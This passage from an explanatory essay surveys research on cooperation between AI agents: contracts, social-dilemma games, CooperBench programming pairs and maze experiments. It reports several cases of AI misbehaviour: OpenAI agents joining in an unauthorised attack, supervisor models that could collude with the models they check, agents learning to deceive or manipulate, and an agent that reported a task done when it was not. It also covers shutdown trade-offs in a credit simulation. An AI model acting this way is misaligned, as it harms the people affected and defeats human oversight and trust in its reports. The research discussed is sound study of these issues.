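The user then pays 9 cents on average, which is less than the flat price, and gets better work.

This depends on telling a good summary from a bad one. If the user's checking program is wrong 20% of the time, the strong model's work passes 74% of the time and the weak model's 50%. The payment then must be at least 4 / 0.24, or about 16.7 cents, and the user pays about 12.3 cents on average, plus the cost of checking. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that evaluating AI work is generally noisy and costly.

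One remedy is to check carefully only when it is worthwhile. The researchers describe an experiment with three older OpenAI models. Under the contract, the user first checked an answer's length, which was free, and paid 3 cents for a long answer without checking further. For a short answer, the user paid to have it compared with an advanced model's answer, and paid the provider 47 cents if it compared well. The user was 14% better off than with the best contract based on length alone. However, the researchers took the probabilities from existing test results and calculated how a profit-maximising provider should respond, which doesn't show that any company or model would respond that way.

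Another experiment gives stronger support to the idea that outside tools can handle much of the coordination. A team of agents had to share a budget across the stages of a project. In one version, a language model divided the money. In the other, the model only estimated how much each stage would improve with more spending, and a conventional algorithm divided the money using these estimates. The second version preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have bought, and its advantage grew as budgets shrank and projects became harder. The agents didn't have to become better at sharing, but they all worked for the same user and so had no competing interests.

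It is less clear that paying for results would make agents cooperate with anyone else. The money goes to the company that provides the agent, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that their model partly conflates the two. As evidence for their model, they cite Anthropic's decision to let its coding agent, Claude Code, choose how long to think and to set its default effort to a middle level. Users complained that its work on complex tasks got worse. But the company made those changes, so the episode shows a provider saving on costs rather than an agent responding to money. The two economists say that agents' own responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" and depends on training. The pricing experiment gives the same reason for caution, since the same regulator's veto worked on Claude Sonnet 4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

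A contract also covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. In its guidance for businesses, Amazon suggests paying a recruiting agent a fixed amount for each candidate it successfully screens and another for each hire. Suppose two departments of one company each use such an agent, and the agents bid against each other for the same engineer. One agent earns its fee, and the company pays a higher salary for someone it would have hired anyway. A human recruiter would probably notice and call the other department. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that AI agents don't come with the common sense and values that help people fill the gaps in their instructions.

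Contracts are most useful between parties who know in advance that they will deal with each other, such as a company and its AI provider. A driver merging in front of a self-driving car has no contract with the car's maker. Dafoe and colleagues hope that technology can fill some of this gap, for example with automated contracts, or tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors that would show who was at fault. Even so, an agent would need cooperative skills to recognise when a contract was worth proposing and to work out what the other side would accept.

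### Waiting for better models

Developers might not need to build cooperation into AI if more capable models learned to cooperate on their own. Shah suggested a milder version of this idea in 2021, since he still expected to fine-tune the language model for cooperation.

Language models have done well at some of the tests that self-play agents failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that untrained language agents can match or beat specially trained ones at *Overcooked*. They also play as well with partners they have never met, probably because they haven't trained with any partner and so have no private habits to unlearn. At *Hanabi*, however, most of them barely score, while specially trained agents come close to a perfect score. The survey adds that it is unclear why language models fail in games like these, where the players have no conflict of interest.

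*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested the third premise more directly, in a setting where an agent loses nothing by helping others. The researchers tested eight language models, each as a group of ten copies working together for 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model, achieved 50%. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance on this task was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

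The comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can be much worse at cooperating. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. Each model worked only with copies of itself, so the study also can't show how well any of them would cooperate with different partners.

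Better reasoning may not settle how an agent behaves, even when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of one model control the charging robots and meet only once. Each might reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so it should cooperate. If the probability of matching choices is *q*, a robot can expect 3*q* points if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, if it defects. Cooperating looks better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

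Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because a robot that finds itself cooperating has good evidence that its copy is cooperating too. Under causal decision theory, the robot should defect, because its choice has no effect on its copy's and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite research in which some learning methods produce agents that act more in line with evidential decision theory, while others produce agents that act more in line with causal decision theory. A highly capable model could follow either theory, so the developer's choice of training method may matter more here than the model's intelligence.

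Waiting for better models is therefore most reasonable where everyone wants the same thing, which is also where Hammond and colleagues expect problems to ease. It is a poor plan for mixed-motive settings, where a more capable agent may just become better at getting the most for whoever it acts for.

### When cooperation does harm

The skills that help an agent cooperate can also help it hurt people, an objection Dafoe and colleagues raised against their own agenda. Better cooperation within a group can harm those outside it, as when criminals use reputation systems on hidden websites to find reliable partners, or sellers collude to keep prices high. An agent that understands what others want also understands their weaknesses, and one that can tell honest messages from dishonest ones has learned much of what it needs to deceive. Bertino and colleagues also worried about agents that predict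 human behaviour well enough to steer people towards decisions that favour someone else. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had authorised, and Mother Jones reported that some agents described themselves as sacrificing their own success for the group.

It would be hard to teach AI agents only the harmless parts of cooperation, because cooperation often depends on penalties. People often sustain it by punishing those who don't take part, and a legal contract works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it.

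Dafoe and colleagues respond with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. They give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, which they think will often be smaller. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, in both biology and history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

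A simple example illustrates the second reason. Suppose two agents normally split $100 equally. If one becomes better at bluffing, it might get $70 and leave the other $30. If both improve equally, each gets $50 again. But if they become better at finding deals that suit them both, they might have $120 to share, or $60 each. The cancellation is less reassuring when threats are destructive. If both agents learn to threaten to walk away, and one in ten negotiations collapses as a result, each averages $45 instead of $50. Dafoe and colleagues reply that even destructive threats often cancel out through deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. But a few decades without nuclear war is a short record to rely on, and agents that negotiate millions of times a day would test their threats much more often than governments do.

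The historical argument is even weaker. Large states and companies may have outlasted their smaller rivals without treating them well, so their success doesn't show that everyone gained.

The hypothesis also depends on the improvements being widely shared. Hammond and colleagues warn that people with stronger or more numerous agents could exploit people with weaker ones. Many recent models perform better when they use more computing power on a problem, so a customer who pays more may get a better negotiator and, in the bluffing example, keep the $70.

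Developers can favour skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that an ordinary message channel is fairly safe, because an agent can ignore it if listening doesn't benefit it. They also suspect that commitments several parties make together, such as contracts, are safer than commitments one party makes alone, because one party can commit to a threat without anyone else's consent. Contracts can still harm outsiders, as an agreement to fix prices would.

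Some agents shouldn't cooperate with each other. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one AI system to check another's work, and Hammond and colleagues note that these schemes fail if the two collude. If a developer trained a model to look for outcomes that suit every party and then used one copy to supervise another, the developer would have to make sure that the supervisor doesn't treat the copy it is checking as one of those parties.

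## Language agents in social dilemmas

The cooks in the kitchen games always earned the same points, so neither could gain at the other's expense. But a language model that books laboratory equipment for one research group, or argues for one department's share of a budget, will deal with people and agents that have different goals. As companies began to give models such work, researchers wanted to know how the models would treat the other parties. They couldn't find out by inspecting a model's billions of learned numbers. Economists had long faced a similar problem with people, and had learned a good deal by having them play simple games for money.

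Such games suit language models, which can play from a written description without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that the Q-learning programs needed. The experimenter knows what every choice is worth, can change one number while keeping everything else the same, and can often compare the results with how people played.

### A grudge and a lake

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 different two-player games for ten rounds each. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. After one scripted partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round.

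GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in the nine remaining rounds and would have earned 72 by cooperating. Defecting earned more only because the scripted partner never retaliated, and the pair together earned 90 points instead of 144. When the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3.

In another game, two players each choose an outing. They score only if they choose the same one, in which case the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4, paired with a partner that took turns, chose its own favourite every time. The two matched in only five of the ten rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating. From round 5 onwards it could correctly predict the partner's next move, but it didn't use the prediction. In the version that Akata,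 Schulz and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, GPT-4 also played with people, and it coordinated with them better when the researchers first asked it to predict the other player's move.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies groups instead of pairs and lets the agents talk. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish never recover. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

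Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80. If each takes 12 again, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

The researchers ran each model 15 times, five times with the lake and five times with each of two equivalent stories about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3%, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs. The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4 Turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. The eight other models in the main comparison had a rate of zero. In a further test with GPT-4o, a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four established agents after three months, and the survival rate fell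 to 33.3%.

Conversation helped the better models, which overused the resource 22% more when they couldn't talk. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, also helped, lengthening survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues compare this sentence to the moral question "What if everybody does that?" However, it also gave the agents the exact sustainable limit, so it may have helped them with arithmetic as much as with ethics. Without group discussion, the models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Many of these lakes probably collapsed because the agents didn't work out what their catches would do, rather than because they were greedy.

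### Models that reason their way to free-riding

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than ordinary language models. This suggests that poor calculation isn't the whole problem, since better reasoning would otherwise be expected to improve cooperation.

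Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, regardless of how much each had put in. With all seven in one group, a token in the pot is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 (1.6/7) to the agent that gave it. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if they all give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives anything.

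The agents also chose in each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend one to give another member one token or to take three away from that member.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
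| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the earlier experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more than it punished. If rewards work, they waste fewer tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another and a punishment destroys four. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understood deterrence.

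The table doesn't establish that reasoning makes a model selfish. The models differ in many other ways, and o3-mini at medium effort had no free-riders. The prompts also didn't give the agents a goal, so when o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would "maximize my own payoff", that goal came from the model.

Newer models without extended reasoning have since behaved much like the free-riders. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four dilemmas. When the agents played a game only once, the five newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but less often in the game with a common pot.

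Here the prompts did state a goal, to maximise the agent's own points, so a model that defects in a one-off dilemma is doing what its principal asked. The result is good evidence that obedient and competent agents will leave each other worse off if nothing else changes, but not that recent models have bad characters.

### Letting the agents write the contract

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In the simplest version, the same agents met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. That is well above the 50% needed for cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, which is the same threshold as in the charging game. In another version, agents met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's past actions.

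The other two changes let agents make binding commitments. A mediator is a third party that chooses for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the charging game, it could promise to cooperate on behalf of both robots if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a robot that delegates alone. A robot that delegates is then committed to cooperating only if the other delegates too, which removes the dilemma. Neither robot could easily make this commitment alone.

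Under a contract, agents give each other points depending on how they act. If a robot that defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points, cooperating becomes the better choice, as it did under the hospital's fine. Unlike the fine, the points go to the cooperator, and the hospital doesn't have to set the amount. In the experiment, the agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which one to use.

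The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulated future in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Mixed group of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
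| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, full reputation records, mediators and contracts can all sustain complete cooperation in theory, but reputation worked poorly in practice. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Reputation worked even worse when agents were also told how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. This is discouraging for online markets, where strangers rely on ratings.

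The success of contracts supports the view that rules can produce much of the cooperation between agents. One good proposal was usually enough, since the other agents only had to recognise it and sign. But the agents still needed some skill. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a sensible mediator, and it earned only 0.24 with mediation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini earned more than 0.85. The simulation also enforced every contract automatically and at no cost, whereas outside the laboratory somebody has to establish who defected and collect the payment.

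### What a long memory does

Repetition needs no contract or mediator, so it would be the most convenient remedy for agents that deal with each other every day. In CoopEval, however, agents saw only the last three rounds, whereas an assistant that has worked with a supplier for a year could have a record of hundreds of dealings.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models in four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so future payoffs mattered a lot, and the researchers prompted the agents to aim for the highest long-term total. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

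Many models defected when they saw no past rounds. When they saw two, cooperation rose sharply in most cases. As they saw more, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, and 20.6% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5% in a game about trust. In the other ten combinations, including several with Llama 3.3 70B, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of how many past rounds the models saw.

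One plausible explanation is that a short memory forces agents to forgive. If one agent defects by accident and the other retaliates, an agent that sees only the last two rounds can no longer see the quarrel two rounds after it ends, while an agent that sees 80 rounds keeps reading about it for 80 rounds, along with any further retaliation it caused. Consistent with this, cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, so the content of the record did more harm than its length.

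The models that stayed cooperative wrote more about future benefits and less about past risks. To test whether this reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the common-pot game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples. Because 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reasoning style from the effect of training the model to cooperate.

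A developer could instead limit how much history an agent sees, but an agent that forgets a supplier's late deliveries after two orders is easy to cheat. It would be better for the agent to keep the record and judge whether an old defection is still relevant to the next deal.

### When is it worth paying your share?

In these experiments, more cooperation was nearly always better for the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a game in which cooperation is sometimes wasteful, so it can distinguish agents that cooperate when it is useful from agents that cooperate automatically.

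Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees how much each player put in. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everything they have left with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

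Suppose five players pay their shares, so that the pool will contain 100 units without the sixth. If she also pays 20, the group reaches the target and she keeps 20 units for certain. If she pays nothing, the group misses the target and she keeps her 40 units with probability 1 − *p*. Paying part of her share is worse than paying nothing, because the target is missed anyway. Paying in full is therefore at least as good when

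20 ≥ 40(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≥ 0.5.

A player who pays is left with 20 units whatever the risk. If she doesn't pay, she can expect 4 units when the risk is 90% and 36 when it is 10%. The threshold is 50% for the group as well, since all six players face the same choice between a certain 20 units and a gamble on 40. The group would get the highest average payoff by paying nothing below 50% and exactly 120 units above it.

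The researchers tested five models of the kind a company might run in large numbers. Each model played with copies of itself at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100%. Perfect play would have earned each player 25.5 units on average.

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
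| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and their contributions barely changed at the 50% threshold. Groups of people who had played by the same rules did respond to the risk, reaching the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

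A very cautious player might reasonably pay at 10% risk to avoid any chance of losing everything. But four of the five models paid even at zero risk, which neither caution nor kindness can explain, because the payment protects nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception, but it treated a 10% risk much like a 90% one.

When the prompt said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk (7.7 units at 10%) to paying a full share at high risk (20.1 units at 90%). Qwen's payments rose only from 6.4 to 10.1 units, and it never reached the target. When the researchers asked them separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly say which strategy had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they didn't act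 on the answer, as GPT-4 hadn't with the partner that took turns.

Qwen's groups failed for a different reason. Its agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so six of them contributed 108 units in total. If one such agent plays with five that contribute their exact share, the total is 118, which is 2 units short of the target. By keeping those 2 units, the agent reduces its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 when the risk is 90%. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups had never missed it.

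The models adjusted somewhat to their partners. Most paid less when grouped with Grok, which paid far more than necessary. But in 1,000 games with five scripted partners, they gave the best possible response in only 186, and each time that response was the equal share they usually paid. Grok paid another 16.2 units on average after generous partners had already met the target. Addition errors may explain some of this overpayment, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

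Huynh and colleagues also simulated competition between the models, as Tewolde and colleagues had done, but with less encouraging results. Within a single group of six, whoever pays least always keeps the most, so copying the best earner favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 agents that kept changing groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Competition improved cooperation in CoopEval because the contracts and repeated meetings had already made cooperators earn more, but it can't be relied on to do so where free-riders earn more.

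### Games that the models may have read about

Paying imaginary units into a shared pool is not a task anyone will deploy an agent to do. The prisoner's dilemma also appears in many textbooks, which a model may have seen in training. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did better on it than on the other three games, and they suspect that this is partly because it is so common in training data. A good score could mean that a model repeated the usual answer from its training data.

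Researchers have tested whether these results depend on the wording of the prompt. Akata and colleagues called the options "F" and "J" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", then changed the letters, the units and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. Huynh and colleagues originally named the type of game in their prompt and told the models that the group "must" reach its target. When they removed this language, four of the five models still paid at zero risk. Models reciting game theory wouldn't make that mistake, since the theoretically correct choice is to pay nothing. The models may have learned a general habit of splitting bills equally during training, but if so, the habit is likely to affect their real work too.

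The complaint that the games are artificial is harder to answer. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports that the story around a one-off dilemma affected whether GPT-4 cooperated. In a story about friends, GPT-4 reasoned that it should cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship, whereas standard theory treats the lack of a later round as a reason to defect. The Concordia contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 gave agents dilemmas described in ordinary language instead of payoff tables. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used it to examine how well such agents generalise across mixed-motive situations, which is closer to what an employer needs to know.

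A cooperation rate from one game is therefore a poor forecast of how often an agent will cooperate at work. Comparisons within a game are more informative. For example, if a model contributes the same amount whether it is told the risk is 10% or 90%, it probably won't adjust to risk any better in a budget meeting where nobody states the risk. This is still an inference, because a real task may contain cues that the game leaves out.

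### Always nice, or nice for a reason

Two agents can cooperate equally often for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate these reasons by changing the agents' circumstances and watching what they did. In their simulation, agents earn credits for tasks and pay 10 credits a round for their computing. The platform shuts down any agent whose balance falls below zero.

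In one example, an agent has 9 credits and another has 20. If the first agent picks option A, it earns 1 credit and the other earns none. The first agent finishes the round with 9 + 1 − 10 = 0 credits and survives. If it picks option B, it earns nothing and the other earns 100. The first agent finishes with 9 + 0 − 10 = −1 credits, and the platform shuts it down.

The researchers varied how they described the other agent and whether future partners would learn of the choice. An agent that becomes more generous when its choices are public is probably protecting its reputation. Concern for reputation doesn't explain generosity that stays the same when choices are private.

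GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits and pleasant tasks when its choices were public. Labels also strongly affected its choices. It often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork", even though both terms described an agent with the same context. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave almost any other agent's credits as much weight as its own and would accept shutdown to keep another agent running. Making its choices public had little effect. It was less protective of an agent that spent its spare credits on video games.

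Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in wording can alter such behaviour, and that the setting is plainly artificial. Of the GLM 5.3 responses they sampled from the private condition, 19% mentioned that the model might be in a test or simulation. They are more confident in the method, which could help explain incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Agents that appeared to sacrifice themselves may have cared about the group, or may have helped only because the others shared their goal. In the second case, these agents should stop helping once their goals diverge from the others'.

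An agent that is always nice is easy for its partners to predict, and a group of such agents will avoid most dilemmas without a contract. But a deployed agent spends its principal's money, and if it pays into every pool, some of that money will go to pools that protect nobody. It will also agree to fix prices if the proposal is friendly, and it is easy to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, where it averaged 0.56 on their scale. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

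A deployed agent therefore needs to take into account whether its contribution can still change the outcome, whether its partner reciprocates and who else its choice will harm. An agent that responds only to its own payoff will defect whenever no contract or future meeting gives it a reason to cooperate, as nearly all the recent models did in the one-off games. An agent should also behave about as well when nobody is watching, because companies will use agents largely for work that nobody has time to watch.

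Developers can test for this with little effort by repeating a game with one thing changed. If they set the danger to zero, the agent should stop paying. If they replace one copy of the agent with a partner that drops out in the last round, the agent should pay a little extra, provided it can see the shortfall coming. If they tell the agent that nobody will see its choice, it should carry on as before.

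## Language agents as colleagues

Unlike the players in a social dilemma, colleagues often gain nothing by letting each other down. Two agents that add features to the same program share the goal of making it run, so they only have to fit their work together. An employer who has seen one agent do a job well might expect two to do it faster. Researchers have tested this by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team.

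### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming jobs from 12 open-source software libraries. Each job is to add two small features to the same program. In the solo version, one agent adds both. In the paired version, each agent gets one feature and its own copy of the program, and can't see the description of its partner's feature. The two can message each other at any time. When both finish, the researchers automatically combine their changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

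Each feature changes 52 lines of code on average. The researchers chose features that would interfere with each other, and their own separate solutions conflicted in 77% of the tasks. They also wrote joint solutions to make sure the features could coexist.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
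| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Across the five models, pairs completed 46% fewer jobs than single agents. Programming skill did little to prevent this drop, since MiniMax-M2 was mid-ranked at programming but the worst at cooperating. The model weakest at programming lost the smallest share, perhaps because it completed few jobs beyond the easiest ones, whether working alone or in a pair.

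Success rates fell further in larger groups, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four in a small test on 46 jobs. Some decline is unavoidable if every agent has to get its own part right. If each did so independently 83% of the time, two agents would succeed 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The actual fall was steeper, so the agents probably also got in each other's way more as the group grew.

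The messages made no measurable difference to success. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9% of the jobs both with and without the message channel. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and for most models this reduced clashing edits. When an agent opened with a plan, the edits clashed 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. In one job, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One option, which makes the function treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, should have been off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. One agent mentioned that the option was now on by default, but neither noticed that this was a mistake.

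The researchers may have encouraged this. They told the agents to prevent clashes and to agree on exact line ranges, but said much less about agreeing on what the code should do.

Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
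- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one case it promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the job done, but the check was missing from the combined program.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange information they needed. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

These are close to the understanding, commitment and communication that Dafoe and colleagues listed in 2020. The percentages come from only 50 attempts, split into 21, 16 and 13 cases, so another sample could easily change their order.

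Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the failures of expectation. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user might be lying. But when two agents work on separate copies of a program, each can check little of what the other tells it.

The experiment is also harder than ordinary teamwork because the agents never saw the combined program. Human programmers would normally merge their work, run the tests and fix what broke. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, but they didn't give people the same tasks. If the agents had been required to merge and test their work before finishing, the tests would have exposed the missing check at once. The agents could then have fixed it without understanding each other any better beforehand. The researchers suggest similar measures, such as pasting the exact line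 that defines a function into a message, but they didn't test them.

### Half a map each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which two agents play a maze game. Both get the same six-by-six maze, but each agent's copy hides about half of the squares. Together, the two copies show the whole maze. The agents discuss the maze in plain language, and a move counts only once both have agreed to it.

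If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, they score

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

A pair that stops 2 steps short on an 8-step route scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

The researchers tested 32 models in three setups: one agent with the complete map, one agent with both half-maps, and two copies of the model with one half-map each. Half of the models solved the complete map almost perfectly. About a third of the models scored significantly lower when a single agent had to combine the half-maps, but virtually all the models scored lower with a partner than alone. Since a single agent could usually put the half-maps together, most of the loss came from having to do it through conversation. The drop was especially large for some distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger models.

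In one such conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one described the square (1, 2), meaning row 1 and column 2, but the other took it to mean column 1 and row 2. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same squares under either reading, so nothing alerted them to the mix-up. Being copies of the same model didn't help, because one wrote an ambiguous message and the other had to interpret it.

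The agent that speaks first has a large influence on how well a pair does. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, their average score was 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it explained its coordinate system, described what it could see and asked for what was missing, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

Davidson and colleagues turned this into a remedy they call relay inference, in which the strong model writes the opening message and a copy of the weak model then takes its place. One opening message from o3 substantially improved the weak models' scores, although o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later worked less well, especially after the weak models had been talking for a while.

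A designer could get much of the same benefit by writing a coordinate system into the instructions. Davidson and colleagues object that nobody can prepare a protocol for every situation or force other companies' agents to follow one. This is a good argument for agents that can set up a shared vocabulary themselves, but a weak reason to leave out the coordinates when one company owns both agents.

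Pairs of GPT-5 agents lost almost nothing even on ten-by-ten mazes, and the failures recorded on the small mazes came from the grading software misreading their answers. Yet GPT-5 pairs lost 42% of their successes in CooperBench. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that misunderstandings come to light later in CooperBench. A partner in the maze can object to the very next move, while the first sign of trouble in CooperBench is a failed test after both agents have stopped work.

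### What only one of them knows

Agents may understand each other and still give too little weight to what the others say. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four agents know the same two points in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. Ben has four points to Ann's two, but each agent starts out knowing two points for Ann and only one for Ben. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

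A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups built on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups built on the other models did so in 17 to 36%. A better model closed most of the gap between groups and the single agent. Human groups have the same weakness, tending to discuss what everybody already knows.

Encouraging agents to trust a lone dissenter would help them in the hiring game, but agents that simply believed everyone more would do worse when one of their sources lies. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

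Telling a group whom to believe may not be enough either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes the paper *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, in which teams often did worse than their best member even when they knew which agent was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

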